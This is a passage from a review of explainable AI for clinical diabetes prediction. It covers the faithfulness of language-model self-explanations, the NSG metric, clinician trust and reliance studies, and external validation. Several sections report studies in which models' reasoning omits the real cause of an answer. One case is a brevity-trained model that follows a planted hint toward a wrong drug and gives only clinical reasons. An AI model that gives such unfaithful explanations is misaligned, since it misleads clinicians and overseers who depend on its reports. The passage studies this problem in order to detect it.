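1. Train a decision tree on the patient data.
2. For each training patient whom the tree classifies correctly, record the path of conditions that led to the answer.
3. Ask a large language model to explain the correct answer in words, following that path.
4. Make altered copies of these patients whose values still satisfy the path, and write explanations for them too.
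5. Train a smaller language model on all of these examples, so that it writes an explanation and then gives an answer.

Without the decision tree's path, the large language model tended to produce rambling explanations. One, for a diabetes case, went through all eight inputs. The path limits the explanation to the inputs that the tree used.

On a diabetes dataset with 768 people and eight inputs, the same size as the Pima file, the small language model classified 85.7% of test patients correctly, compared with 76.6% for the decision tree and 78.8% for XGBoost. These are averages over three random splits with only 77 test patients each, so one patient changes a single split's accuracy by 1.3 points. The explanations never mentioned an input missing from the patient's description and never misquoted a value, but 1.7% of their steps contained a false comparison, such as treating a smaller number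 as the larger one.

ReSS produces self-explanations, shaped by a tree during training, because the small language model makes the prediction itself once trained. The results above therefore do not mean that its text describes the tree. The model's accuracy is 9 points higher than the tree's, so the two must disagree on at least 9% of patients, and for those patients the tree's path cannot be the reason for the model's answer. Yi and colleagues found that the extra accuracy disappeared when they replaced the input names with labels such as "Feature A", which suggests that it came from general medical knowledge.

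To test the explanations, the researchers replaced some inputs with "unknown" and asked the language model for a new answer. Hiding inputs that the explanation had not mentioned made little difference, while hiding those it had mentioned reduced accuracy sharply, as one would expect if the explanations were faithful. However, the altered training records had "unknown" only for inputs outside the tree's path. The model was therefore trained to answer without those inputs but not without the ones on the path, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

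An explanation that follows a decision tree also repeats the tree's errors. An example path for the diabetes data includes the condition "BMI > 9.625". Almost no living adult has a BMI below that, so the condition probably separates women with a recorded BMI from those whose missing value appears as 0. A language model prompted to explain this condition may well generate a false medical reason for it.

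### Measuring self-explanations with NSG

Researchers test a language model's explanation of its own answer by checking whether it helps someone predict the model's answer about a similar patient, because there are no SHAP values or decision tree to compare the text with. If the explanation is that glucose determined the answer, an observer should expect the same answer for a patient with the same glucose and a different age.

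Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG). An observer sees one patient, the model's answer and a second patient, and predicts the model's answer for the second. The observer does this once without the explanation and once with it. Then

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

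The denominator is the observer's error rate without the explanation, so NSG is the share of those errors that the explanation removes. If the observer makes 20 errors in 100 predictions without the explanation and 12 with it, the NSG is 8/20, or 40%. An NSG of 100% means the observer makes no errors with the explanation, 0% means the explanation doesn't help, and a negative value means the observer does better without it.

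If the second patient is very different from the first, the observer has to guess how the model uses characteristics the explanation never covered. Mayne and colleagues used pairs of real records that differed in at most two characteristics, after sorting measurements such as glucose into categories. Using real records also avoids the impossible patients that artificial changes can create.

### What the scores show

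Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs from seven datasets. Three were medical (diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer), and the other four covered income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five language models served as observers.

Every model's explanations helped, with NSG ranging from 11% for the smallest model to 37% for the best. Across datasets, NSG was lowest for the moral dilemmas (6.0%) and highest for the Pima data (42.8%). Very small models did worst, but among the large commercial models, bigger models did not reliably produce better self-explanations.

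The score depends on the observer as well as the explanation. The weakest observer improved from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of 34%), and the strongest from 79.4% to 84.2% (an NSG of 23%). None of the observers was a person, so the figures don't show how much a doctor would learn.

Most of the gain came from reasoning that another model could have supplied without any access to the one being explained. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, NSG fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Across the five model families, the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the original gain. The researchers reasonably treat the remaining 2 to 4 percentage points as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings.

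They also counted explanations as "highly misleading" if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was between 5% and 15%, depending on the model. This includes cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway, so it probably overstates the harm done by the text. Still, if a 6% rate carried over to a clinic that saw 50 patients a day, the clinic would get about three such explanations daily.

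### A simple rule can produce a high score

NSG may be high on the Pima data largely because language models predict diabetes in a simple way. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that Olmo3-7B, a small language model, answered "yes" for every woman whose description put her glucose in the diabetic category and "no" for 99% of the others. Its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor, and its NSG on these data was 76.7%.

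One sentence is enough to describe such a rule. Suppose an observer who doesn't know the rule predicts 70% of the answers correctly, and one who has read that glucose determines the answer predicts 93%. The NSG is 0.23 / 0.30, or 76.7%. The same sentence would work for every patient, and any language model with basic medical knowledge could write it without looking at the answers. It would therefore be useful to compare the explanations' NSG with that of a fixed sentence about glucose, because only a gain over the fixed sentence would show that the explanations contain anything specific to the patient.

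An explanation can also faithfully describe an unsound rule. Smith and colleagues chose examinations at which the women did not have diabetes, so few if any can have had a two-hour glucose of 200 mg/dL or more. The "diabetic" category in the descriptions must therefore start lower, perhaps at 126 mg/dL, the threshold for fasting glucose. In one example, Olmo3-7B's reasoning also addressed whether the woman already had diabetes, rather than whether she would develop it.

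### When the answers change and the text does not

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers train models to keep it short. To test how this affects faithfulness, Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three language models on competition mathematics with three methods that reward brevity, then measured the NSG of the reasoning on the same seven datasets.

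The table shows Olmo3-7B before and after one form of training, which set a target length in the instructions and penalised any departure from it. NSG fell in 11 of 15 settings, most of all on the Pima data.

| Olmo3-7B on the Pima data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when glucose is in the diabetic category | 100% | 91% |
| "Yes" when glucose is prediabetic | about 1% of all other women | about half |
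| "Yes" when glucose is normal | about 1% of all other women | about a quarter |
| Consistency | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| NSG | 76.7% | 11.8% |

Consistency is the share of repeated answers about the same patient that match the model's most common answer. At 83.5% consistency, about one answer in six differs from the most common one. An observer can't predict these differences from any explanation, so inconsistency limits how high NSG can be. Across all seven datasets, the lower limit accounted for about 70% of this model's loss.

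After the training, the reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. This was partly true, since higher glucose still made "yes" more likely. But the answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and a doctor could not have known this from reading the text. A clinic can detect the change by running the model ten times on the same patient and counting how often it answers "yes".

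Shorter reasoning does not always have this effect. One method cut the reasoning of another model, Qwen3-8B, by 65%, while the model's NSG rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The length of an explanation therefore does not reliably indicate its faithfulness, and developers have to repeat the test after any further training.

### Two patients who differ only in genetic risk

Even before this training, when its NSG on the Pima data was 76.7%, Olmo3-7B sometimes gave a misleading explanation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two Pima women with the same characteristics. Both are between 30 and 40, have had four to seven pregnancies and have obesity, prediabetic glucose, normal blood pressure and normal insulin. The only difference is that one has a low "genetic diabetes risk" and the other a medium one. (This label presumably stands for the diabetes pedigree function.)

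The model answered "no" for the woman with low genetic risk and "yes" for the other. Its reasoning about the first woman mentioned her low genetic risk but gave glucose as the main determinant. Three observers who read this reasoning wrongly predicted "no" for the second woman, because her glucose was the same. All three had correctly predicted "yes" without the reasoning.

A doctor would find the explanation sensible, and it would be accurate for most patients, but for this woman it left out the one fact that reversed the answer when changed. The second answer might have differed by chance, but chance is unlikely to be the usual cause of such reversals in a model that is 99.4% consistent.

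The same pattern appeared beyond this pair. Across the three models before training, reading the reasoning made observers 2 to 3 points less accurate when the model's answer differed between the two patients. The gains came from pairs in which the answer stayed the same. Mayne and colleagues found that, in such pairs, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. So explanations seem to help largely by making observers less likely to expect a small difference to change the answer, which misleads them when it does.

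An average NSG therefore cannot show that the explanation for one patient is faithful. In the example with 93% accuracy, the 7% of predictions that are wrong are likely to concentrate among patients near a boundary, such as women with prediabetic glucose and a family history of diabetes. These are the patients for whom a doctor most needs to know what determined the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. A developer can report NSG separately for pairs in which the answer changes. For an individual patient, a clinic can change one characteristic at a time, query the model again several times and compare its answers with its explanation.

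### Hidden influences in medical exam questions

In the Pima tests, the observers had to work out which of a patient's characteristics mattered, but with exam questions, researchers can plant an influence and see whether the model's reasoning reveals it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues took 150 multiple-choice medical questions and added a sentence favouring a wrong answer, for instance that most colleagues believed it was correct. Before the models were trained to be brief, the added sentence raised the chance of that wrong answer by 21 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording.

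Another language model then read the reasoning and judged whether the added sentence had influenced the answer. Training made this only slightly harder to judge for most models, but much harder under the strictest length target. Qwen3-8B's reasoning did not mention the added sentence in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, compared with 6% before training.

One question described a 15-year-old with muscle rigidity and a high temperature after surgery. The correct treatment was dantrolene, but a sentence added to the question favoured cyproheptadine. Both the original model and the version with shorter reasoning chose cyproheptadine. The original model's explanation gave the added sentence as the reason, which would have alerted a doctor. The other version's explanation gave clinical reasons for the drug and did not mention the sentence.

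If a patient's record includes a colleague's opinion, such as "probably diabetic", that remark could influence a language model's diabetes prediction without appearing in its explanation. A developer can test for this by removing the remark and asking the model again. If the answer changes but both explanations cite only glucose and BMI, the first explanation left out the remark's influence.

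## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A faithful and medically sensible explanation does little for patients if doctors decide no better with it than without it. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether they do. These experiments measure four different outcomes:

- reported trust, or how far clinicians say they trust the model or its explanation
- understanding, which clinicians either rate for themselves or demonstrate in a test
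- reliance, or whether clinicians act on the model's advice
- accuracy, or how often their final decisions are correct

A good result on one outcome is weak evidence about the others. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which intensive-care doctors prescribed treatment with advice from a model. Adding a feature attribution to the advice brought no benefit. The doctors' self-reported understanding of the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations changed their behaviour.

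### Accepting more advice or better advice

In an invented example, doctors make 100 yes-or-no decisions about whether a patient needs a blood test for diabetes, each with advice from a risk model. They accept 70% of the advice without an explanation and 90% with one, and these rates are the same for right and wrong advice. Rejecting the advice means doing the opposite, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice makes the correct decision.

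| Model | Advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80 times | 70% | 56 | 6 | 62 | 14 |
| Right 80 times | 90% | 72 | 2 | 74 | 18 |
| Right 40 times | 70% | 28 | 18 | 46 | 42 |
| Right 40 times | 90% | 36 | 6 | 42 | 54 |

With the better model, the explanation raises correct decisions from 62 to 74, although the doctors also accept 18 pieces of wrong advice instead of 14. With the worse model, correct decisions fall from 46 to 42. The doctors responded to the explanation in the same way both times. If they accept a share *a* of all advice and the model is right a share *p* of the time, the share of correct decisions is

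ap + (1 − a)(1 − p).

This rises with *a* only if *p* is above 50%. So a study can find that explanations improved accuracy even if they only made doctors more willing to follow a good model. The doctors in the example would have done even better by accepting all of the model's advice, which would have given 80 correct decisions.

If the model is right exactly half the time, as in Orłowska's study of COVID-19 admissions, half of the decisions will be correct whatever the acceptance rate.

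A useful explanation would help doctors tell good advice from bad. Suppose it led them to accept 90% of right advice but only 40% of wrong advice. They would then make 84 correct decisions with the better model and 72 with the worse one, beating the model in both cases. *Determinants of physicians’ referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to tell two situations apart "discrimination" and a general inclination to act "response bias". In the table, the explanation changed only the doctors' response bias. An experiment can detect that pattern only if it includes wrong advice and reports how often doctors accepted it.

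### Explanations of a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately included bad advice from a model in their study, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. They recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician judged nine written cases of patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, six of which came with model predictions. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The main outcome was accuracy.

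Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they were given a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the predictions were systematically biased, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The 4.4-point gain includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so it overstates what the explanation contributed. On these figures, a model would lower accuracy overall if it were biased in this way for more than about 28% of patients (4.4 / (4.4 + 11.3)).

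The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These explanations were faithful and medically implausible, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, yet the clinicians' accuracy did not recover. The pneumonia researchers were developers looking for faults in a whole model, whereas a clinician is focused on one patient and may not expect to find faults.

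Jabbour and colleagues used image-based explanations, which may have made the bias harder to recognise. A highlighted area on an X-ray shows where the model found something but not what, and a doctor can easily supply a sensible reason. A SHAP chart for a diabetes model names each input, so doctors might be more likely to object to "insulin: 0". It would be worth repeating the experiment with tabular data before assuming that doctors would catch such errors.

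### Risk scores in general practice

Cancer risk scores are closer to diabetes models because they also turn a few facts about a patient into a probability. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) presented 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer to 157 British general practitioners (GPs). The GPs estimated each patient's risk and said how inclined they were to refer the patient to a specialist. They then saw an algorithm's risk estimate and could revise their answers.

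The GPs changed their inclination to refer in 26% of the 3,140 judgements but reversed their decision in only 3%, or about 94. The algorithm had most effect when a GP had underestimated the risk. Half of the GPs also received information about how researchers had built and tested the algorithm and how accurate it was. Kostopoulou and colleagues report that this information gave them a more favourable view of the algorithm but had no discernible effect on their decisions, so reported attitudes and reliance differed here too.

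According to Rago and colleagues, the same group then tested an explanation by giving GPs a chart of how much each of the patient's features counted in the prediction, based on the algorithm's regression weights (Pálfi and colleagues, 2023). The chart increased neither the GPs' trust in the algorithm nor their use of it. Pálfi and colleagues suspected that the GPs had found it hard to understand. Such a chart could be close to a faithful account of the calculation, so faithfulness alone evidently does not change decisions.

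An explanation may also have had little room to make a difference. In an earlier paper, *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, the group found that GPs often revised their judgements after seeing an algorithm's estimate, without any explanation of the individual prediction. The researchers attribute this partly to the GPs' generally positive view of risk algorithms, but warn that this goodwill could fade with use, since people tend to lose trust in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make mistakes.

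These experiments cannot show whether GPs recognise bad advice from the algorithm. In the 2025 study, Kostopoulou and colleagues counted a referral as appropriate if the algorithm put the patient's risk above 3%, the threshold in British guidelines. By this standard the algorithm is never wrong, and a GP who moves towards its advice always improves. The 2022 study used cases from the same set. Its finding that decisions became more consistent with the 3% threshold is therefore clearer evidence that GPs relied on the algorithm than that their decisions became more accurate.

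The 2025 study also found that GPs' values limit how far any risk estimate, explained or not, can change their decisions. After judging nine patients, 200 GPs answered questions about their values. They were more likely to refer if they saw greater benefits for patients in referral, or if they thought a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary referral. The algorithm did not significantly weaken these influences. In the group's earlier research, 165 GPs had taken part in two studies about a year apart, one on bowel cancer and one on cancers of the upper digestive tract. Those inclined to refer in one study tended to be so in the other. Two doctors can therefore agree that a patient's diabetes risk is 20%, understand exactly why the model gives that figure, and still disagree about whether to order a test.

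### Reading the top bar and misreading the number

Rago and colleagues tested whether readers understand these charts. They used QCancer, a British cancer risk score, and compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which reports how much the predicted risk changes when one feature is reset to a healthy person's value. For the invented diabetes patient, Occlusion-1 would report 42 percentage points for glucose and 30 for BMI, compared with SHAP's 28 and 17.

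The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each read four invented cases, such as a 65-year-old smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing, whose predicted risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach was 31.9%. Two cases had a SHAP chart and two had an Occlusion-1 explanation, either as a chart or text. Participants rated their understanding and trust from 0 to 10. They also chose which of four descriptions explained what a feature's percentage meant, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

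| Medical students | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating of understanding, out of 10 | 6.2 | 6.8 (chart), 6.7 (text) |
| Chose the correct description, approximately | 24% | 39% |

Most of the students (86%) correctly named the most important feature on the chart in at least three of the four cases. But they did no better than guessing when asked what SHAP's percentages meant, even though the chart had instructions next to it. They did better on this question with Occlusion-1, but the difference could be due to chance. Among the public, about 32% chose the right description for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1.

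The test may have been too strict, because one of the wrong options described the percentage as the "portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", which is close to how developers often describe SHAP. Still, a student who thinks this way could easily assume that removing a risk factor would remove its portion of the risk. For the invented patient, that student would expect normal glucose to lower the risk by 28 points, when the formula gives 42.

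In a study by Rago and colleagues, members of the public and students both reported slightly more trust in Occlusion-1 than in SHAP, by about 0.4 points out of 10. Much of this preference may be due to format. Members of the public rated their understanding 0.80 points higher for Occlusion-1 text than for SHAP charts, but only 0.04 points higher for Occlusion-1 charts than for SHAP charts. The results for students were less clear. The researchers did not test SHAP in text form because they saw no simple way to write it accurately. Participants made no medical decisions, so the study provides no evidence about reliance or accuracy.

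### Adding a clinical explanation to SHAP

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) measured reliance directly. It compared three displays: the model's result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a written clinical interpretation. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians judged six written cases, and the order of the displays varied between participants.

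The study measured acceptance as "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from a first answer towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees a model's estimate of 50% and changes her answer to 35%, the weight of advice is 15/30, or 0.5. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

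Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with both SHAP and the clinical interpretation. Trust, satisfaction and usability correlated with acceptance. The average usability score, out of 100, was 60.3 for the result alone, 68.5 with SHAP and 72.7 with both SHAP and the interpretation. Clinicians' average confidence in using the system, out of 5, also rose across these three conditions, from 2.75 to 3.30 to 3.49.

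This is good evidence that a clinical text makes advice more persuasive. But weight of advice measures how far doctors move towards the advice, whether or not it is right. If the patient's true risk were 20%, the doctor in the example would have made her estimate worse and still scored 0.5. The clinical interpretation also adds medical knowledge that doesn't necessarily describe the model, as in Zhu and colleagues' intensive-care study. A hospital that chose its display only by how much doctors followed the advice might choose the one that made them least likely to reject bad predictions.

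### Why the experiments disagree

Several studies report that explanations improve accuracy, but some tested only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did so, and acknowledges that wrong advice could have different effects. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* also concerns correct advice. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes clinicians more likely to accept it improves accuracy, even an explanation that contains no information.

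*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a larger trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which the AI's advice was correct for 80% of cases. Fifty expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head scans without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus marks on the scan. When the advice was correct and came with marks, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A reader who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would then be right 88% of the time.

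The readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, which seems to contradict Jabbour and colleagues' warning. This is probably partly because most of the advice was correct. With 50 scans, there are 40 chances to reject correct advice and 10 to accept wrong advice. A reader who rejects 20% of the correct advice and accepts 60% of the wrong advice makes eight errors of the first kind and six of the second. A worse model would reverse the balance, so neither result supports a general rule that clinicians should trust AI more or less.

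The odds ratio of 1.84 compares explained advice with no AI, so it combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study that separated the two. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% when the display also highlighted the relevant parts of the scan. The difference between the last two figures is about seven correct readings out of 875, which could easily be due to chance. The neurosurgeons also saw the explanation last, so some may have benefited from looking at the scans again. The review judged only eight of its studies (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias.

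Expertise accounts for some of the remaining variation. In the X-ray study, physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited considerably more than specialists from correct advice with explanations. In the head-scan trial, the less experienced clinicians were particularly likely to find the marked scans more useful than predictions alone. Specialists have less to gain because they already get more cases right. Non-specialists may also be less able to recognise wrong advice, so experiments that give only correct advice probably underestimate the risk of explanations most for this group.

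The task may matter most for diabetes, because gains from explanations of scans may not carry over to risk models. A mark on a head scan shows a doctor where to look for blood herself. If SHAP gives glucose a share of 2.0 in a risk prediction, she cannot confirm that share by examining the patient. She can check whether the glucose value is correct and whether the direction of its effect makes sense, but these checks are a much weaker test of the prediction.

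### Experiments with diabetes tools

Studies of diabetes tools have focused on trust and understanding. *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) presents a dashboard that shows a patient's risk, charts of the contributing factors and a chat window for questions. For each input, it shows the range of values that most influenced the model next to the range that medical literature associates with risk. A doctor can then see, for example, whether BMI starts to raise the model's predicted risk at about the same value as in the research.

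Thirty healthcare professionals tried the system, and the researchers assessed their trust and how understandable, useful and actionable the system was. Most participants said it helped them evaluate a patient's risk and make recommendations, and most of their questions in the chat were about the model's explanations. The researchers conclude that scientific evidence "calibrated" trust and encouraged critical evaluation. Showing that trust was calibrated would require evidence that it fell when the prediction was wrong, which general ratings of trust cannot provide.

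Evidence from the literature can also support a false explanation. Suppose the dashboard listed the invented patient's blood pressure as raising her risk and cited a sound study linking hypertension to diabetes. The citation would be correct, but the statement about the model would still be wrong. Samimi and colleagues recognise that evidence alone is insufficient because it does not reflect how a model reaches its output, so they score explanations for faithfulness with a test much like OpenXAI's.

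*Measuring Clinician Trust in Diabetes Prediction through Explainable AI* (Lemma, Wakjira and Degefa, 2026) is a pilot study that has not yet passed peer review. It used real patient profiles from an Ethiopian hospital and a questionnaire about SHAP and what-if explanations. Clinicians reported more certainty when the explanations agreed with their clinical intuition, but remained sceptical in cases with unusual laboratory results. This suggests that their trust depends on plausibility. The researchers also claim a benefit for "appropriate reliance", which a questionnaire about trust cannot establish.

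*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes closer to a proper test. Clinicians first chose an insulin dose without help, then saw the model's dose, and then saw an explanation as well. In ten cases, the researchers made the explanation faulty by shuffling which contribution belonged to which feature, without telling the clinicians. They measured the effect on dose accuracy and confidence. If faulty explanations helped as much as real ones, the benefit would come from the mere presence of an explanation.

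The researchers weakened this design by asking experts to remove any faulty explanation that resembled a rare but possible clinical situation. The remaining ones should have been easier to recognise as wrong than a plausible error, such as attributing the prediction to the invented patient's blood pressure. Ten cases are also very few. Shuffling tests whether clinicians notice a bad explanation, but clinics also need evidence on whether good explanations help them notice bad predictions.

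A developer could test this for a diabetes screening tool by using past patients whose blood test results are known. The model would advise testing or not testing each patient, and its advice would be wrong for, say, a fifth of them. One group of doctors would see only the advice, and another would also see the explanation. If the explanation reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 70% to 50%, the study would need about 90 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the decisions are independent.

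The study needs more decisions than this because those made by the same doctor tend to be similar. Kostopoulou and colleagues allowed for this in their 2025 study by using a correlation of 0.116 between a GP's responses. If each doctor judges 20 patients, four of them with wrong advice, the same correlation raises the 90 decisions needed in each group to about 121, which requires about 30 doctors per group. The developer should also report how often doctors accept right advice, since doctors who became more suspicious of all advice would also reject more of the wrong advice.

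### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians generally like feature attributions but want help reading them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, participants praised SHAP charts for their colours, bars and quick overview. Several didn't understand the units at first, and one said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. Some asked for normal ranges next to the patient's values. For patients with the nerve disease ALS, *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* concludes that clinicians need a verbal explanation to understand SHAP values well enough. The clinicians in Lemma and colleagues' diabetes study preferred short written summaries to plots.

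These requests are easy to meet. A display could show that the patient's two-hour glucose is 160 mg/dL, that a normal value is below 140, and that the model would estimate her risk at 8% instead of 50% if her glucose were normal.

Other preferences call for more caution. One clinician in the cardiovascular study approved of a SHAP chart because its top-ranked input was what they "would have guessed at first glance". That clinician was judging plausibility, which developers also measure with rating scales. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study with clinical scenarios, doctors and people standing in for patients both value explanations of causes and mechanisms, while patients are more satisfied with what-if explanations. A display that presented SHAP values or what-if figures as causal would please its readers but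 mislead them.

Some clinicians also have little time for explanations. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) studied explanations of COVID-19 risk predictions and found that some participants rushed through the questionnaire. The researchers argue that understanding a model well enough to trust it takes a lot of time. According to Rago and colleagues' summary of the results, participants found the attribution charts easy to interpret, but there was no evidence that the charts increased trust or satisfaction compared with predictions alone.

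Clinicians often want to know what to do with a prediction more than how the model produced it. Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians emphasised how to use the output in their existing work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians largely left it to institutions to judge whether a system was trustworthy. Lemma and colleagues similarly found that institutional accreditation influenced trust more than anything else. But the Dutch clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty and errors. A clinic that introduces a diabetes model should therefore tell doctors what to do when they disagree with a prediction, and whom to inform if an explanation exposes a fault.

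## Deciding whether a clinic may rely on the model

A clinic considering a diabetes model may have explanations of its predictions and figures on how often those predictions were right. Several researchers argue that the clinic should base its decision on the figures, and that an explanation cannot justify acting on a prediction about one patient.

### The case for validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to fulfil supporters' hopes of building trust, making models transparent and reducing bias when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient. They recommend rigorous validation on both the developer's own data and outside data, and caution against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

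In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) warn, as Rudin does, that the reasons an explanation method gives may not be the real reasons for an opaque model's prediction. These reasons give a doctor what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. If the prediction is wrong, they can also mislead whoever investigates the mistake. A rule requiring explanations could also exclude complex models that are more accurate at tasks such as reading scans.

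Some suggest treating a model more like a drug. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they trust the regulator that reviewed those trials. The philosopher Alex John London, quoted in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), adds that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" if nothing offsets the loss of accuracy.

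The comparison with drugs holds only if the model has been tested in clinical trials. Babic and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared most AI devices, usually without a clinical trial, because they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. They therefore want more trials, at least for higher-risk devices.

Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explaining a judgement from justifying it, which means showing that it is a good one. Even a faithful explanation does not justify a prediction. High glucose and obesity explain why the invented formula gives a patient a 50% risk, but justifying that figure would require evidence that about half of women like her develop diabetes.

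### The case for keeping explanations

Validation can miss faults that an explanation reveals. The pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death would probably have passed a test at any hospital that also sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. The researchers found the danger by reading a rule. Ghassemi favours using explanations to audit models and find their biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk she gave in 2020. She objects to offering them as reassurance at the bedside, and cited an experiment in which people caught fewer of a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when they could not.

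Explanations can also help a patient contest a decision. Suppose a clinic refuses a woman a place on a diabetes prevention programme because her predicted risk is 8.3%. That number alone gives her little to dispute, but if she learns that the model counted her glucose as normal, she can reply that nobody measured it. This only works if the explanation is faithful, since a false one could lead her to dispute a blood pressure reading that the model never used.

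Another argument is that patients are owed reasons for decisions that affect them, even if the reasons would change nothing. A doctor can often meet this obligation without explaining the model, for example by telling the invented patient that her two-hour glucose is in the prediabetes range and that trials have shown that prevention works for people like her. But if the clinic allocated places by score alone, giving her reasons for the decision would require explaining her score.

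Babic and colleagues largely agree about such cases. When a model helps to ration something scarce, such as dialysis machines, they would use a readable model from the outset, even if it is somewhat less accurate. They also accept that complex models may add little when there are few inputs, as in many diabetes models. A clinic can then validate a readable model, so it seldom has to choose between readability and validation.

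### The same explanation at two clinics

In a hypothetical example, a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%, so it flags 80% of the women who will develop diabetes and leaves 75% of the others unflagged. Two clinics each use it on 2,000 women. At the high-risk clinic, 35% develop diabetes, as in the Pima file, and at the general clinic, 10% do.

| | High-risk clinic | General clinic |
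|---|---|---|
| Women who develop diabetes | 700 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 560 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 325 | 450 |
| Share of flags that are right | 63% | 26% |

A woman with a glucose of 160 and a BMI of 34 could get the same explanation at both clinics. It would say that her glucose added 2.0 to the log-odds and her BMI added 1.0, compared with a woman whose values are all normal. The explanation would be faithful and medically sensible, yet a flag is right about two times in three at one clinic and one time in four at the other.

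Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between clinics, for example if one sees patients at an earlier stage of the disease. The general clinic therefore has to test the model on its own patients rather than assume that the 26% it calculated from figures published elsewhere will hold.

### External validation and calibration

To validate the model externally, the general clinic could take the records of 2,000 women it examined at least five years ago, enter their values into the unchanged invented formula, and compare the predictions with what happened in the five years after each examination. The clinic flags women with a predicted risk of at least 10%, which here means everyone with high glucose. The invented results below match the flags in the previous table.

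| High values | Women | Predicted risk | Developed diabetes | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,070 | 4.7% | 26 (2.4%) | 2.4% |
| BMI only | 320 | 8.3% | 14 (4.4%) | 4.3% |
| Glucose only | 190 | 19.8% | 20 (10.5%) | 10.9% |
| Glucose and BMI | 420 | 50% | 140 (33%) | 33% |

The formula puts the four groups in the right order, but its calibration is poor. It predicts 325 cases in total, but there were 200. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% range for the last group's true risk is about 29% to 38%, well below the predicted 50%. At the high-risk clinic, the formula would instead underestimate the risk for flagged women, because 63% of them develop diabetes and it never gives a risk above 50%.

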